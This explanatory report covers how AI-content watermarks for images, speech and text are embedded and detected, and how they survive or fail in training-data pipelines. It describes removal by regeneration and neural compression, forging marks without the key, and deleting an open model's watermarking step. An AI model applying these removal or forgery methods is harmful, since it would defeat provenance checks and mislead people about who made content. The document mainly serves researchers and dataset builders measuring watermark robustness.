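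Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, encoded and decoded watermarked images with this autoencoder. Detection of one watermark, Recipe, fell from 100% to 1% at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is no better than chance. The researchers attribute this to the autoencoder's suppression of fine detail, where Recipe hides its pattern. Three other watermarks, Stable Signature, PRC and Tree-Ring, survived undamaged. This result may overstate their robustness, because the images carrying them were generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 and had therefore already passed through the same autoencoder's decoder.

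Other generators use a tokenizer that converts a picture into a sequence of tokens from a fixed list, much as a language model does with text. Meintz and colleagues tested Recipe and two marks added to finished images, RivaGAN and ZoDiac, on the tokenizers of two such generators. Detection of all three fell from 100% to about 1%. The team's own watermark, WIAR, influences which image tokens the generator picks. Their results on how well it survives Stable Diffusion's autoencoder are inconsistent. Detection for one model was 100% in one experiment and 85% in another, and for a second family of models it was between 54% and 64%.

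The outcome depends on which watermark is paired with which encoder, so a developer has to test the pair in use. The tests did not include SynthID, the watermark in the flooded-street picture.

### From a web page to tokens

Text pipelines often start from Common Crawl too. It distributes each crawl in several forms, including WARC files, which contain the full HTML and the server's headers, and WET files, which contain only extracted plain text, without the page's tags. Hugging Face built FineWeb, a large open English corpus, from WARC files using trafilatura, an open-source program that tries to keep the article and drop the menus and advertisements.

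A detector scores each token of the flood-insurance paragraph using the key and the few preceding tokens, called the window, so most of the steps below damage the signal only near the text they change.

| Step | Effect on a watermark in the wording | What else is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the HTML | None | Nothing yet |
| Extract the main text | A few scores lost at each cut | Tags, and AI labels outside the article |
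| Normalise characters | Usually slight | Marks made of unusual spaces or characters |
| Filter by language and quality | None in the documents kept | Whole documents |
| Remove duplicates | None in the copy kept | The number of copies |
| Cut into chunks | Same pattern, spread over shorter pieces | The link between pieces, unless each has a document ID |
| Tokenise | None if the text can be recovered | Nothing |

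Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) used a two-token window in their tests in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*. With that window, deleting a sentence changes the context of only the next two tokens, so ten such cuts in a 400-token article would spoil 20 scores, or 5%. An extractor that wrongly keeps 400 tokens of readers' comments does far more harm, because half of the tokens the detector scores are then unmarked.

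Phan and colleagues describe methods that hide a signal in whitespace or special Unicode characters rather than in the words. Normalisation damages these marks much more than marks in the words, and a routine step that collapses spaces and replaces unusual characters can erase them completely.

Chunking preserves the pattern but leaves less evidence of it in each piece. Fernandez and colleagues give the example of a text in which the key favours 65 of 100 tokens, where chance would give about 50. The p-value is roughly one in a thousand. At the same rate over 400 tokens, it would be about one in a billion. A developer who cuts a 400-token article into four can recover the stronger result by scoring the pieces together, but only if a document ID links them.

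Removing duplicates can even help a collection-level test, because repeated phrases are not independent evidence. For this reason, Fernandez and colleagues count each distinct window only once.

Tokenising text is normally reversible, so an investigator can turn the new model's tokens back into words and split them again with the tokeniser that the watermark detector expects. Image tokens are harder to recover. When Meintz and colleagues fed generated images back into the tokeniser of RAR, one of the generators they tested, only about 65% of the original tokens reappeared.

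### When a model rewrites every page

Rewriting a page replaces its words. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that synthetic data is now a standard part of training large language models, and that much of it consists of web pages rephrased by another model. WRAP, a 2024 method, restated pages in different styles. The Nemotron-CC project then rephrased two trillion tokens for its pretraining corpus. Later, BeyondWeb added summaries and continuations, and REWIRE rewrote low-quality documents. Niklaus and colleagues have released their own rewritten corpus, FinePhrase, with 486 billion tokens.

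This is ordinary processing, but OpenAI's tests, described earlier, suggest that rewording a passage removes most of the mark.

Pretraining corpora may lose even more, because some heavier rewrites produce better models than plain paraphrase does. Niklaus and colleagues trained small models on equal parts of rewritten and original text and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. Models trained on DCLM, a well-filtered, unrewritten web corpus, scored 13.77. Scores were slightly lower with Wikipedia-style paraphrases (13.14) and condensed versions (13.17), but higher when each page was turned into a mathematical word problem (15.31) or a table with a question (14.83). A developer who followed these results would turn the insurance paragraph into an exercise about premiums, which would keep hardly any run of Claude's original words.

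Rewriting is also cheap. A rewriting model with one billion parameters did as well as one with 27 billion, and the team estimates that its recipe costs up to 30 times less than earlier methods. The loss is limited because half of the training text in these experiments was original, and rewriting doesn't affect the marks in that half.

Rewriting also turns human text into synthetic text. The generators in these experiments were open-weight models, which produce text without a watermark by default, so a forum post from 2009 can become machine-written prose with no watermark. A watermark detector run on the finished corpus would then miss nearly all of its synthetic half. The builder's log of what was rewritten would be far better evidence of which text is synthetic.

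The builder could add a new watermark when rewriting documents with a language model. Fernandez and colleagues, at Meta, tested this by having models apply a watermark as they paraphrased existing text. It worked well on books and Wikipedia articles but poorly on code, which must still run after rewriting. Larger models preserved meaning better, but smaller ones allowed a stronger watermark, which suits a pipeline that already uses a small model to save money. The paper cites a similar method from 2011 that Google Translate presumably used to keep its own translations out of later training data. Such a watermark identifies the rewriting step but not the original author, so a rewritten forum post from 2009 would carry it too.

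### What a pipeline could keep

*Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) found no complete system for tracking where training data comes from and noted that signals embedded in content are hard to search. A sidecar record, which is stored separately for each item and linked to it by an ID, avoids the search problem and most of the losses described above.

For an image, the pipeline should copy out the whole manifest before the first resize and validate it immediately, because certificates expire. It should save the validation result, the reason for any failure, the IPTC fields, the file's hash, the addresses of the image and the page, the time of capture and any AI label on the page. For text, it should record the page address, the time of capture, the ID of the source document, and the model and prompt behind any rewriting. The time of capture may show whether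 a given generator existed when the crawler found the item. It also helps an investigator choose the right detector, since Phan and colleagues warn that providers change their keys and models over time.

Much of this requires no new software. img2dataset already records the image address, hash and Exif data, and its `save_additional_columns` setting copies further columns from the list of links. If a builder includes the page address and capture time in that list, the setting can save them with each image. Keeping the manifest requires extra code but little storage. The img2dataset documentation gives 240 terabytes for 5.8 billion LAION-5B images. If 0.54% of them had manifests of 100 kilobytes each, which is a guess, the manifests would add about three terabytes.

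A saved manifest, like one recovered from a repository, will not match the resized picture. Unless the original file still exists, an outsider must take the builder's word that the manifest matched it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends contractual warranties alongside the technical signals, and a company that buys a dataset could ask for the sidecar records in the contract.

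### Testing a pipeline with planted items

No published study appears to have followed marked images from a web page through download, resizing and encoding and reported how many marks remained after each step. For text, Phan and colleagues found that evaluations mostly test individual samples, and called for tests on realistic pipelines. Multiplying survival rates from separate experiments doesn't give a reliable rate for the whole pipeline, because a watermark may survive resizing alone and compression alone but fail after both if resizing leaves it too weak to survive compression.

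A developer can measure the loss directly by planting marked items:

1. Make marked items and an equal number of unmarked ones that otherwise resemble them. Give each image a manifest, an IPTC declaration and a watermark that the team can read. For text, use an open-source watermark with the team's own key, as a stand-in for commercial marks whose keys are secret. Vary the subjects and lengths, or the duplicate filter may delete the items as near copies.
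2. Check every mark before the run. Use a proper C2PA validator for the manifests, since one user's post on OpenAI's forum reports that images uploaded to ChatGPT lose theirs.
3. Put the items on a website that the team controls and start the pipeline from the first fetch. Track each item by an ID in its sidecar record.
4. Save a copy after every step and run all the detectors on it. Count deleted items separately from items that remain but have lost their mark.
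5. Keep the output away from real training runs.

The two counts in step 4 are used for different estimates. Suppose a team plants 1,000 marked documents, the filters keep 400, and the detector finds the mark in 100 of those. Survival is 25% among the documents kept and 10% overall. The team can divide the number of detections by 0.25 to estimate how much marked text the finished dataset contains, or by 0.10 to estimate how much entered the pipeline. Both estimates assume that the planted documents resemble the real ones and that the team subtracted the expected false alarms before dividing.

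A few hundred items are enough for most decisions. If none of 300 planted manifests survives, the true survival rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a rate of 1% would produce no survivors only about one time in 20. The bound is three divided by the number of items, so 3,000 items with no survivors would lower it to 0.1%. If about half of the marks survive, a test of 400 items estimates the rate to within five percentage points.

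A watermark detector with a 1% false-positive rate will flag about three of 300 items that have no mark left. Running it on unmarked items as well shows how many detections to expect by chance. If it flags 12 of 300 marked items and three of 300 unmarked ones, the difference is three percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so a few marks have probably survived.

The unmarked items used to measure a detector's false-positive rate should come from the same crawl as the real data. Lee and colleagues tested a detector for visible watermarks, such as photo agencies' logos. It found 96% of them in a standard test set but only 52% in images from CommonPool, and their figures imply that its false-positive rate rose from 2.5% to nearly 9%. Confirming a rate as low as 0.1% requires testing about 3,000 unmarked items without a false positive. For text, these are easy to find because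 any crawl from before 2020 contains millions of pages that no current chatbot could have written.

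## Image and audio watermarks under compression, resizing and re-generation

An image has usually lost its manifest by the time it reaches a training set, so its watermark is the only provenance signal left in the file. The best image watermarks now withstand JPEG compression, resizing and cropping almost perfectly. But many watermarks disappear when a neural network compresses and reconstructs an image. Editing tools and training pipelines do this routinely, for purposes other than removing watermarks.

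### How a learned watermark is made

Engineers designed early digital watermarks by hand. One method stored a message in the least important digits of the pixel values. Ordinary edits easily destroyed such marks. Current systems learn their rules using two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a picture and a message made of bits (ones and zeros) and returns a slightly altered picture. The decoder takes a picture and guesses each bit of the message.

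An encoder network hides a message in a picture, and a decoder network reads it back. Between these steps, the training software damages the picture at random, and may crop it, darken it or compress it as a JPEG. When the decoder gets bits wrong, the software adjusts both networks. Over hundreds of thousands of rounds, the encoder learns to store the message in patterns that survive the damage.

*Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes this training for an open watermark from Meta. A third network tries to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, which pushes the encoder to hide its changes. This conflicts with robustness, because making a mark more robust tends to make it more visible. When the team trained for both goals from the start, the decoder never got more than 50% of the bits right, no better than guessing. They had to train a strong, visible mark first and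 then make it fainter. The finished system hides 256 bits. It computes its pattern on a copy of the picture resized to 256 by 256 pixels, enlarges the pattern to fit the original, and weakens it in smooth areas such as sky, where people would notice it.

Google's SynthID has the same basic design for images. Google adds the mark after generation so that one encoder can serve all its current and future image models, according to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025). The decoder returns a detection score as well as the message, so it can find a mark even when the message is too damaged to read. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026.

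A picture keeps the version of the SynthID watermark it had when it was released. Google can improve the decoder at any time, but someone examining an old dataset may need detectors for several versions. Google can also leave some pictures unmarked, such as nearly uniform ones, because any mark on them would be visible.

### How many bits must match

The decoder outputs a value for every bit even when a picture has no watermark, so many detectors count how many bits match the expected message. On an unmarked picture, each bit should match half the time. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual formula for the chance that an unmarked picture passes this test. The formula divides the number of bit strings that match well enough by the number of possible strings.

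Suppose the message has 48 bits and the detector may wrongly flag at most one unmarked picture in a million. The detector must then require at least 41 matching bits. Of the roughly 281 trillion possible 48-bit strings, about 88 million match the message in 41 or more places, so this threshold would wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in 3.2 million. A threshold of 40 would wrongly flag about one in 605,000, which is above the limit.

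Editing the image lowers the bit accuracy, the share of watermark bits the decoder still reads correctly. If the errors are independent, detection falls as follows.

| Bit accuracy after the edit | Marked pictures still detected |
|---|---|
| 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 95% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 85% | 57% |
| 80% | 23% |
| 75% | 6% |

At a bit accuracy of 75%, halfway between guessing and a perfect reading, the detector misses 94% of the marked pictures. On average, 36 of the 48 bits match, but detection requires 41. A longer message tolerates much more damage. With 256 bits, about 167 must match for the same false-positive rate, and a decoder with 75% accuracy averages 192, so it would still find nearly every marked picture.

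The coin-toss assumption is usually wrong. Gowal and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the bits a decoder reads from unmarked pictures do not behave like fair coin tosses. If some bits are more likely to take one value, or several tend to change together, the true false-positive rate can be far above one in a million. Gowal and colleagues prefer to set the threshold by scoring a large collection of real unmarked pictures, and to let the detector abstain when a score is unclear.

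Many papers report only average bit accuracy, which also differs from survival, the share of marked items still detected. An average of 91% could mean that every picture kept 91% of its bits, in which case a 256-bit detector would find them all. It could also mean that 82% of the pictures kept every bit and 18% lost the mark completely, since a picture with no mark still matches about 50% of the bits by chance.

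### JPEG, resizing, cropping and screenshots

Gowal and colleagues watermarked 10,000 photographs with SynthID-O, the version of SynthID that Google offers to outside partners, and with seven rival watermarks. They applied 30 common edits to each, first at random strengths and then at the harshest setting in a range that kept the picture usable. The false-positive rate was 0.1%. At random strengths, SynthID-O survived 99.98% of the time, and the best rival, Meta's Watermark Anything, survived 90.62% of the time. The differences between the watermarks were much larger at the harshest settings.

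| Edit, at its harshest setting | SynthID-O (Google) | Watermark Anything (Meta) | Video Seal 1.0 (Meta) | TrustMark-Q (Adobe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality loss, such as compression | 99.99% | 99.4% | 99.98% | 99.99% |
| Colour changes | 100% | 84% | 99.7% | 99% |
| Spatial changes, such as cropping and rotation | 99.97% | 76% | 52% | 26% |
| Several edits together | 98% | 56% | 31% | 21% |
| All 30 edits | 99.7% | 83% | 77% | 69% |

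All four marks survive compression, but three often fail after a crop or rotation, which moves the pattern away from where the decoder looks for it. A heavy crop would often make TrustMark unreadable, and TrustMark is the open mark that could serve as a soft binding and direct a validator to the right repository.

Google ran these tests on its own product, although its method is stricter than most. The team used one detection threshold for all edits, as a deployed detector must. The team says earlier papers chose a new threshold for each edit, which makes a watermark look more robust than it is.

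Souček and colleagues ran Meta's test on 1,000 images from Meta AI. Pixel Seal's bit accuracy was 98% after compression, 95% after geometric edits such as cropping, and 91% when the team cut the picture to half its area, changed its brightness and saved it as a low-quality JPEG. TrustMark-Q's accuracy fell to 54% after the same combination of edits, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Google's and Meta's tests agree about TrustMark but contradict each other about other marks. Watermark Anything did best of the rival marks in Google's test of combined edits, but its bit accuracy was only 62% in Meta's. Microsoft's InvisMark kept 94% of its bits in Meta's test, slightly more than Pixel Seal, but Google detected it after fewer than 8% of the harshest combinations of edits. The tests used different pictures, sizes and edits, and each company's own mark came first overall. Fritz notes that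 robustness has to be defined for a particular "channel", or set of changes. A test on the edits in a dataset builder's own pipeline is therefore more useful to the builder than an overall ranking.

WAVES, a 2024 benchmark, was meant to standardise the edits and attacks used to test watermarks. Gowal and colleagues consider it relatively comprehensive but point out that it omits several kinds of noise.

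The effect of resizing on a watermark depends on the details of the pipeline. Pixel Seal's decoder shrinks every picture to 256 by 256 pixels before reading it, so img2dataset's default size should remove little the decoder would have used. The white borders that img2dataset adds could do more harm. In the flooded-street picture, they would fill a third of the square and squeeze the watermark pattern into the rest, so trimming them before running the detector would make sense. SynthID-O was designed around squares of 512 by 512 pixels, and a 256 by 256 copy has only a quarter as many pixels.

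OpenAI says that watermarks "can be more durable" than metadata under screenshots but gives no survival rate. A screenshot usually resizes and recompresses the picture and often crops it, so the row for several edits together is probably the best guide. That would mean SynthID survives screenshots extremely well and several open watermarks survive poorly.

Video is harder because video formats compress more heavily. On clips from Meta's own video generator, Pixel Seal's bit accuracy was 86% after compression and 70% after compression, cropping and a brightness change together. For the second test, Souček and colleagues also report an average score of 25.6, on a scale where 10 means that chance would match the message that well once in ten billion tries. The average would have been about 10 if every clip had 70% of its bits correct, and about 31 if 40% of the clips had every bit correct and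 the rest matched only half their bits, as expected by chance. The reported score is closer to the second case, so a large share of the edited clips had probably lost the mark, while others kept it nearly intact.

### Pictures that a neural network rebuilds

The blogger might ask an AI editor to remove a lamp post from the picture of the flooded street. Many such editors encode the entire picture as latents, change some of them, and decode them all again, so the decoder produces every pixel in the new file, including those far from the lamp post. A developer who trains on stored latents puts the picture through only the encoding step.

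Results from Meintz and colleagues' autoencoder tests, described earlier, varied widely between watermarks. Zhao and colleagues tested four watermarks by passing marked images through two image-compression neural networks built by other researchers. Three of the watermarks disappeared more than 99% of the time. The exception was StegaStamp, which alters images much more visibly than the others.

The team presented this as an attack, but someone who only wanted to save disk space could run the same networks and lose the watermarks unintentionally, and the owner of the files might never know.

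Watermarks survive JPEG compression better than neural compression, partly because their designers include JPEG in the training. Neural compressors are also better than JPEG at discarding detail that people cannot see, and an invisible watermark consists entirely of such detail.

Designers can also add such networks to the simulated damage. Gowal and colleagues say they tested SynthID against weak regeneration, including by autoencoders, and ensured that it held up, but they give no survival rate. The flooded-street picture, which carries SynthID, may therefore keep its watermark through a light re-encoding.

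### The argument that faint marks can always be removed

Zhao and colleagues also gave a general argument that an attack they call regeneration can remove watermarks. The attacker adds random noise to a picture, or to its latents, which obscures the watermark and some fine detail. A generative model then rebuilds a clean picture from the noisy one. The model restores plausible detail but cannot restore the watermark, because the mark can no longer be reliably distinguished from the noise.

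Their theorem shows that, after the noise is added, detecting a watermark is at least as hard as deciding which of two overlapping bell curves a single number came from. The distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations, is the size of the change the watermark made divided by the size of the noise, assuming that converting the picture to latents does not magnify the mark. In one of their examples, the noise was 1.16 times as large as the mark, which puts the centres 0.86 standard deviations apart. At a false-positive rate of 1%, no present or future detector could then find more than about 7% of the marks, even with the secret key.

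A second theorem shows that if the model can rebuild an unmarked picture well from that much noise, it can rebuild the marked one almost as well.

The argument assumes that the watermark makes only a small change to an existing picture, measured by the sum of squared differences between pixels. It also assumes that the generative model can remove noise at least several times as large as that change without altering anything important in the picture. "Provably removable" therefore applies only to faint watermarks. Removing a stronger watermark takes more noise, and with enough noise the model starts to produce a different picture.

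The experiments fit this account. In tests on 500 photographs and 500 AI-generated pictures, regeneration removed the three fainter watermarks almost every time. Judging by the paper's quality measurements, StegaStamp changes the pixels roughly four to five times as much as SSL, the faintest of the three. Removing StegaStamp took a diffusion model and a lot of noise, which reduced the quality of the pictures.

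All four of those marks are older than the systems companies now deploy, so the 99% figure should not be applied to SynthID. The theorem does apply to SynthID, because it is also a faint change to a finished picture, but only testing can show how much noise it would take to remove the mark. Google does not claim that removal is impossible. Gowal and colleagues call perfect security impossible and say they aim to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they can.

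### Marks in the structure of the picture

Zhao and colleagues suggested that a watermark could avoid their result by changing the picture's overall structure. A diffusion model gradually turns a grid of random noise into a picture, and the starting noise influences where everything goes. A watermark in that noise leads to a different picture of a flooded street, perhaps with the cars in other places. Because there is no nearly identical unmarked version, the distance used in the theorem becomes very large and the theorem's guarantee is weak.

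Tree-Ring, the watermark tested as an example, transforms the starting noise mathematically to separate coarse patterns from fine ones, then sets ring-shaped parts of the result to zero. To find the mark, a detector runs the generation process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the rings. Tree-Ring survived the regeneration methods that removed the fainter marks.

However, Fritz reports that Tree-Ring lowers image quality and makes a model's pictures less varied, and that a neural network can easily learn to recognise the pattern. Gaussian Shading, a later method, confines the starting noise to one region set by the key. A single image then looks normal, but a thousand images with the same key resemble each other too much. According to Fritz, PRC avoids both problems by using a secret code to choose a new region for each image.

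These marks don't suit every provider, because a company has to build them into a particular generator, while SynthID can mark any finished picture. Reading them is also slow, because the detector has to run a diffusion model in reverse for each image. Gowal and colleagues gave this as a reason to avoid such marks, since they expect people to run detectors far more often than encoders. The computation needed might make these marks impractical for a crawl of a billion pictures.

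According to the 2025 survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, Zhao's method starts from the marked picture's own latents, whereas CtrlRegen, a newer attack by Liu and colleagues, starts from fresh noise with no watermark. A mark in the original starting noise then has no direct route into the new picture. So Tree-Ring's success against the 2023 methods is weak evidence that structural marks withstand regeneration in general.

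*Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes an encoder that adds the mark to the latents just before the generator decodes them. Bit accuracy averaged 95.2% across many edits, compared with 97.8% for a similar pixel watermark. When several edits were combined, the figures were 84% and 97%. The marked images looked about as natural as those with the pixel watermark, but their pixels changed roughly four times as much. By Zhao's theorem, an attacker would therefore need about four times as much noise for the same guarantee of removal, though this prediction still needs to be tested experimentally.

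The latent mark has another advantage for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads an image generator can switch off a separate watermarking step by deleting one line of code. Rebuffi and colleagues instead trained the generator, or its decoder, to produce marked pictures itself, and found this easier with latent marks than with pixel marks.

Since 2023, watermark designers have made much more progress against ordinary edits than against regeneration. An investigator can reasonably expect a current SynthID mark to survive being posted on a blog, screenshotted and resized, but it may not survive regeneration with a good image model.

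### Speech and neural codecs

SynthID also marks speech by embedding a pattern in the waveform. In a video, it marks the images and the soundtrack separately. In an example Rijo gives, Google's Gemini app finds a mark in the audio between the tenth and twentieth seconds but none in the images.

Locating a watermark within a recording is particularly useful for training data, because dataset builders cut long recordings into short clips. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) presents a method that identifies which sections of a speech recording carry a watermark. If a podcast contains an hour of human conversation and a watermarked twenty-second synthetic advertisement, a dataset builder can use this method to remove the advertisement and keep the conversation. With a detector that gives one answer for the entire file, the builder would have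 to keep or discard the whole podcast.

Neural codecs, the audio equivalent of image autoencoders, are a threat to speech watermarks. One network turns a recording into a short series of tokens, and another turns them back into sound. The rebuilt voice may sound the same even though almost every sample in the waveform has changed. Many speech models train on these tokens, and some calling and storage systems could use the same codecs to save space.

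An audio codec that keeps only what listeners can hear may discard an inaudible watermark, unless the watermark's designers trained it to survive that codec or a similar one. A mark that survives MP3 compression may therefore fail after a neural codec. OpenAI's announcement of SynthID for audio gives no survival rate for either codec.

A developer who stores only tokens should run the detector on the original recordings before tokenizing them and save the result with each clip. The developer could also run clips with known watermarks through the same codec to measure how many marks are still readable after decoding.

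### Forged marks and closed detectors

Someone can also put a watermark on a picture that no AI generated. Fritz describes research in which attackers without the secret key trained a network on watermarked and unwatermarked images, then used it to make pictures that fooled the real detector. Forging an open watermark such as Pixel Seal takes even less skill, because anyone can download the encoder and run it on a photograph.

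Robustness makes false attribution easier, because a detector that tolerates small edits will also accept a marked picture after someone has changed a face or a sign in it. The company behind the mark may then appear to have generated something it didn't. Fritz suggests using a strict mark for secure verification alongside a tolerant one for general detection. SynthID's designers made each mark depend on its picture, so that an attacker cannot simply copy it from one image to another. Gowal and colleagues also suggest checking a suspicious picture against a database of fingerprints, since a forged image would have the mark but no matching entry.

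Because watermarks can be forged, a detected watermark needs support from other evidence in a dispute about who made an image. A single forged mark does little harm to a training set, but large-scale forgery could distort the count of synthetic images. For example, photographers who object to scraping might add an openly available AI watermark to all their work, hoping developers will exclude it.

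Keeping the detector private makes forgery and removal harder, because attackers learn a lot from repeated queries, but it also prevents people from using it to check a dataset. Gowal and colleagues expected detectors to run on most of what people share online, including during "training data creation". Google's public SynthID Detector, announced in October (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*), works for content from Google and its industry partners. But it covers only four companies and bars bulk queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). OpenAI has offered verification through its API since July, though its tool was at first limited to OpenAI's own content. Someone with a dataset of a billion images could therefore need Google's cooperation to count the SynthID marks in it, even if many were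 intact.

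## How a text watermark is written and read

Text watermarks are possible because language models generate words partly at random. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and separate sampling software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "overcast" has a probability of 80% and "grey" 20%, the software picks "grey" about one time in five. The software normally uses a new random number for each pick and then discards it. To add a watermark, it computes these numbers from a secret key instead, so anyone with the key can recompute them later and check whether the words match them.

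### The Gumbel-max scheme

Scott Aaronson's 2022 proposal, now known as Gumbel-max, is the simplest way to do this, and several newer schemes build on it. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The software combines the window (the last three tokens in the paper's tests) with the secret key and each candidate token v. A hash-like function turns each combination into a number R_v between 0 and 1. These numbers look random to anyone without the key, but the same inputs always give the same number. The software then writes the token with the largest R_v^(1/p_v), where p_v is the model's probability for token v.

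Suppose a model has written "Most home policies do not cover flood" and only four words could come next.

| Candidate | Probability p | R from key and window | R^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| damage | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.160 |
| losses | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.452 |
| claims | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.019 |
| repairs | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.349 |

The software writes "losses". "Repairs" has a higher R, but because its probability is low, the software raises that R to the tenth power, which shrinks it. "Damage" is the most likely word, but its R is low here.

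A different key or window would give different R values. Over many keys, "damage" would win half the time, which matches the probability the model gave it. The selection works like a race in which each word covers a distance of -ln R_v at a speed of p_v. The word with the largest R_v^(1/p_v) finishes first. In this example "losses" finishes at 0.79, "repairs" at 1.05, "damage" at 1.83 and "claims" at 3.99. The distances follow an exponential distribution, so each word's chance of winning is proportional to its speed. The speeds add up to 1, so each word wins with probability p_v.

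### Reading the mark

The detector splits the text into tokens, recomputes R for each one, and adds up -ln(1-R) over the whole text. It doesn't need the model's probabilities. "Losses", with an R of 0.82, adds 1.71 to the total. In unmarked text, R is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average score per token is 1. In marked text, the chosen tokens tend to have a high R, so the average is higher.

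For T unmarked tokens, the total follows a Gamma distribution with shape T and scale 1, so its mean is T and its standard deviation is √T. The detector computes its p-value from this distribution. In *TextSeal2*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) give an example sentence with ten scored tokens. The total is 23.9, compared with about 10 expected by chance, which gives a p-value of 0.00046, or about one in 2,200.

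This calculation requires independent scores, so the detector counts each window-token pair only once. Sander and colleagues checked TextSeal's version of the test on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages, and the false-positive rate never exceeded the rate they had set.

### Shifting the probabilities

The green-list scheme, which appeared at about the same time as Gumbel-max, changes the model's probabilities instead. The software uses the key and window to divide the vocabulary at random into green and red tokens, usually half and half, then adds a fixed amount to the model's raw score for every green token. Adding 2, for example, multiplies a green token's odds against any red one by about 7.4. The detector counts the green tokens and calculates the probability of getting that many by chance.

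This changes the model's writing even on average over all keys. For example, a model might give "overcast" a probability of 80% and "grey" 20%. Half the time, both words have the same colour and their probabilities stay the same. Otherwise, the probability of "overcast" either rises to 97% or falls to 35%. Its average over all keys is 73%, so the watermark raises the frequency of "grey" from 20% to 27%.

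Gumbel-max and the schemes that AI companies have described since are "distortion-free", meaning that each token keeps its original probability when averaged over all keys. The blogger Sean Goedecke gives an example to correct a misunderstanding about Claude. If Claude gives "overcast" an 80% probability and "grey" 20%, readers will see "grey" 20% of the time with or without the watermark.

In Sander and colleagues' tests of TextSeal, people saw little difference in quality between marked and unmarked answers. They compared 6,000 pairs in five languages and called 79% of them ties. They preferred the marked answer in 643 pairs and the unmarked one in 620.

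However, a provider normally uses one key at a time. Li Xiang, first author of OpenAI's technical report on textGrain, gave an example in an interview with a Chinese newspaper (樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%. The average across keys is still 50%, but under any single key the odds are uneven and the model's word choice is less random.

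With a fixed key, Gumbel-max leaves no randomness, so the same prompt always produces the same answer, and a repeated window of tokens can trap the model in a loop. Google, OpenAI and Meta have each found a different way to restore some randomness, which weakens the signal.

### SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal

Google's SynthID-Text, which Anthropic also uses, chooses each token by a tournament. The software draws several candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. In each round, the key and window assign every token a 0 or a 1. A 1 beats a 0, and ties are settled at random. Suppose the draw is "damage", "losses", "damage" and "repairs", and only "damage" has a 0 in the first round. Then "losses" and "repairs" go through to a second round with new digits. Averaged over many keys, the digits favour no word, so each word keeps its original probability.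 Ten rounds would need 1,024 candidates, so in practice the software calculates how each round changes the probabilities instead of drawing them all. The detector recomputes the digits of each token in the text and checks whether more of them are 1s than chance would produce.

Google's second detector for SynthID-Text is a trained classifier. Sander and colleagues rejected it because it has no guaranteed false-positive rate and did badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Their criticism of the classifier's accuracy is weaker than their point about the missing guarantee, because they work for a competitor and could not reproduce Google's results.

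OpenAI's textGrain limits how much of each choice the key can determine. The limit is a share, β, of the choice's entropy, which measures how open the choice is. Entropy is zero when one token is certain, one bit for a fair coin toss, and 1.74 bits for the four flood words. With a β of 0.5, the key could determine at most 0.87 bits of the flood-word choice, and fresh randomness would determine the rest. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes the steps. The software uses the key and window to sort the vocabulary into blocks and fill a table with random scores, with a row for each block and several columns. It then uses a method called optimal transport to divide each block's probability among the columns, favouring cells with high scores as far as the limit allows. The software uses the key to pick a column, then fresh randomness to draw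 a block from that column and a token from the block. All columns are equally likely and each block's shares add up to its original probability, so the scheme is distortion-free. The detector rescales the score of each chosen cell to between 0 and 1 and adds up the results with the same formula as Gumbel-max.

Meta's TextSeal uses Gumbel-max with two keys and picks one at random for each token. The detector has no record of which key produced each token, so it has to average the scores from both. If the keys are used equally often, averaging halves the signal but reduces the noise only by a factor of √2, so the detector needs twice as many tokens to reach the same confidence. Meta's default setting uses one key 90% of the time, which lowers the increase to about 22%. TextSeal2 avoids this loss by merging the numbers from both keys into one set and blending in fresh noise before choosing the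 token, so every token carries a signal from the same merged key. Meta could also publish one of the two keys for anyone to use. In Sander and colleagues' tests, the published key alone was enough to detect the mark in 67% of 200-token answers.

The newest scheme, in Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2026), also uses Gumbel-max with several secret keys. Mistral reports detection rates of 91% to 95% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

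### Length and freedom of choice

If the model was certain of a token, the key had no influence on it, and the token's score averages exactly 1, the same as in unmarked text. For other Gumbel-max tokens, Sander and colleagues derive an average score of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n when the chosen token had a probability of 1/n. That gives 1.5 for a probability of one half, 2.08 for one quarter and 2.93 for one tenth. Most of the evidence therefore comes from places where the model could easily have written something else.

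The table below compares two imaginary texts under Gumbel-max. In the first, every token is a choice between two words with probabilities of 90% and 10%. In the second, the probabilities are 99% and 1%, as they might be in a routine calculation.

| Scored tokens | Average total, unmarked | Total needed at a 1% false-positive rate | Average total, marked, 90/10 choices | Average total, marked, 99/1 choices |
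|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 68 | 63 | 52 |
| 100 | 100 | 125 | 126 | 105 |
| 200 | 200 | 234 | 251 | 210 |
| 400 | 400 | 448 | 502 | 419 |

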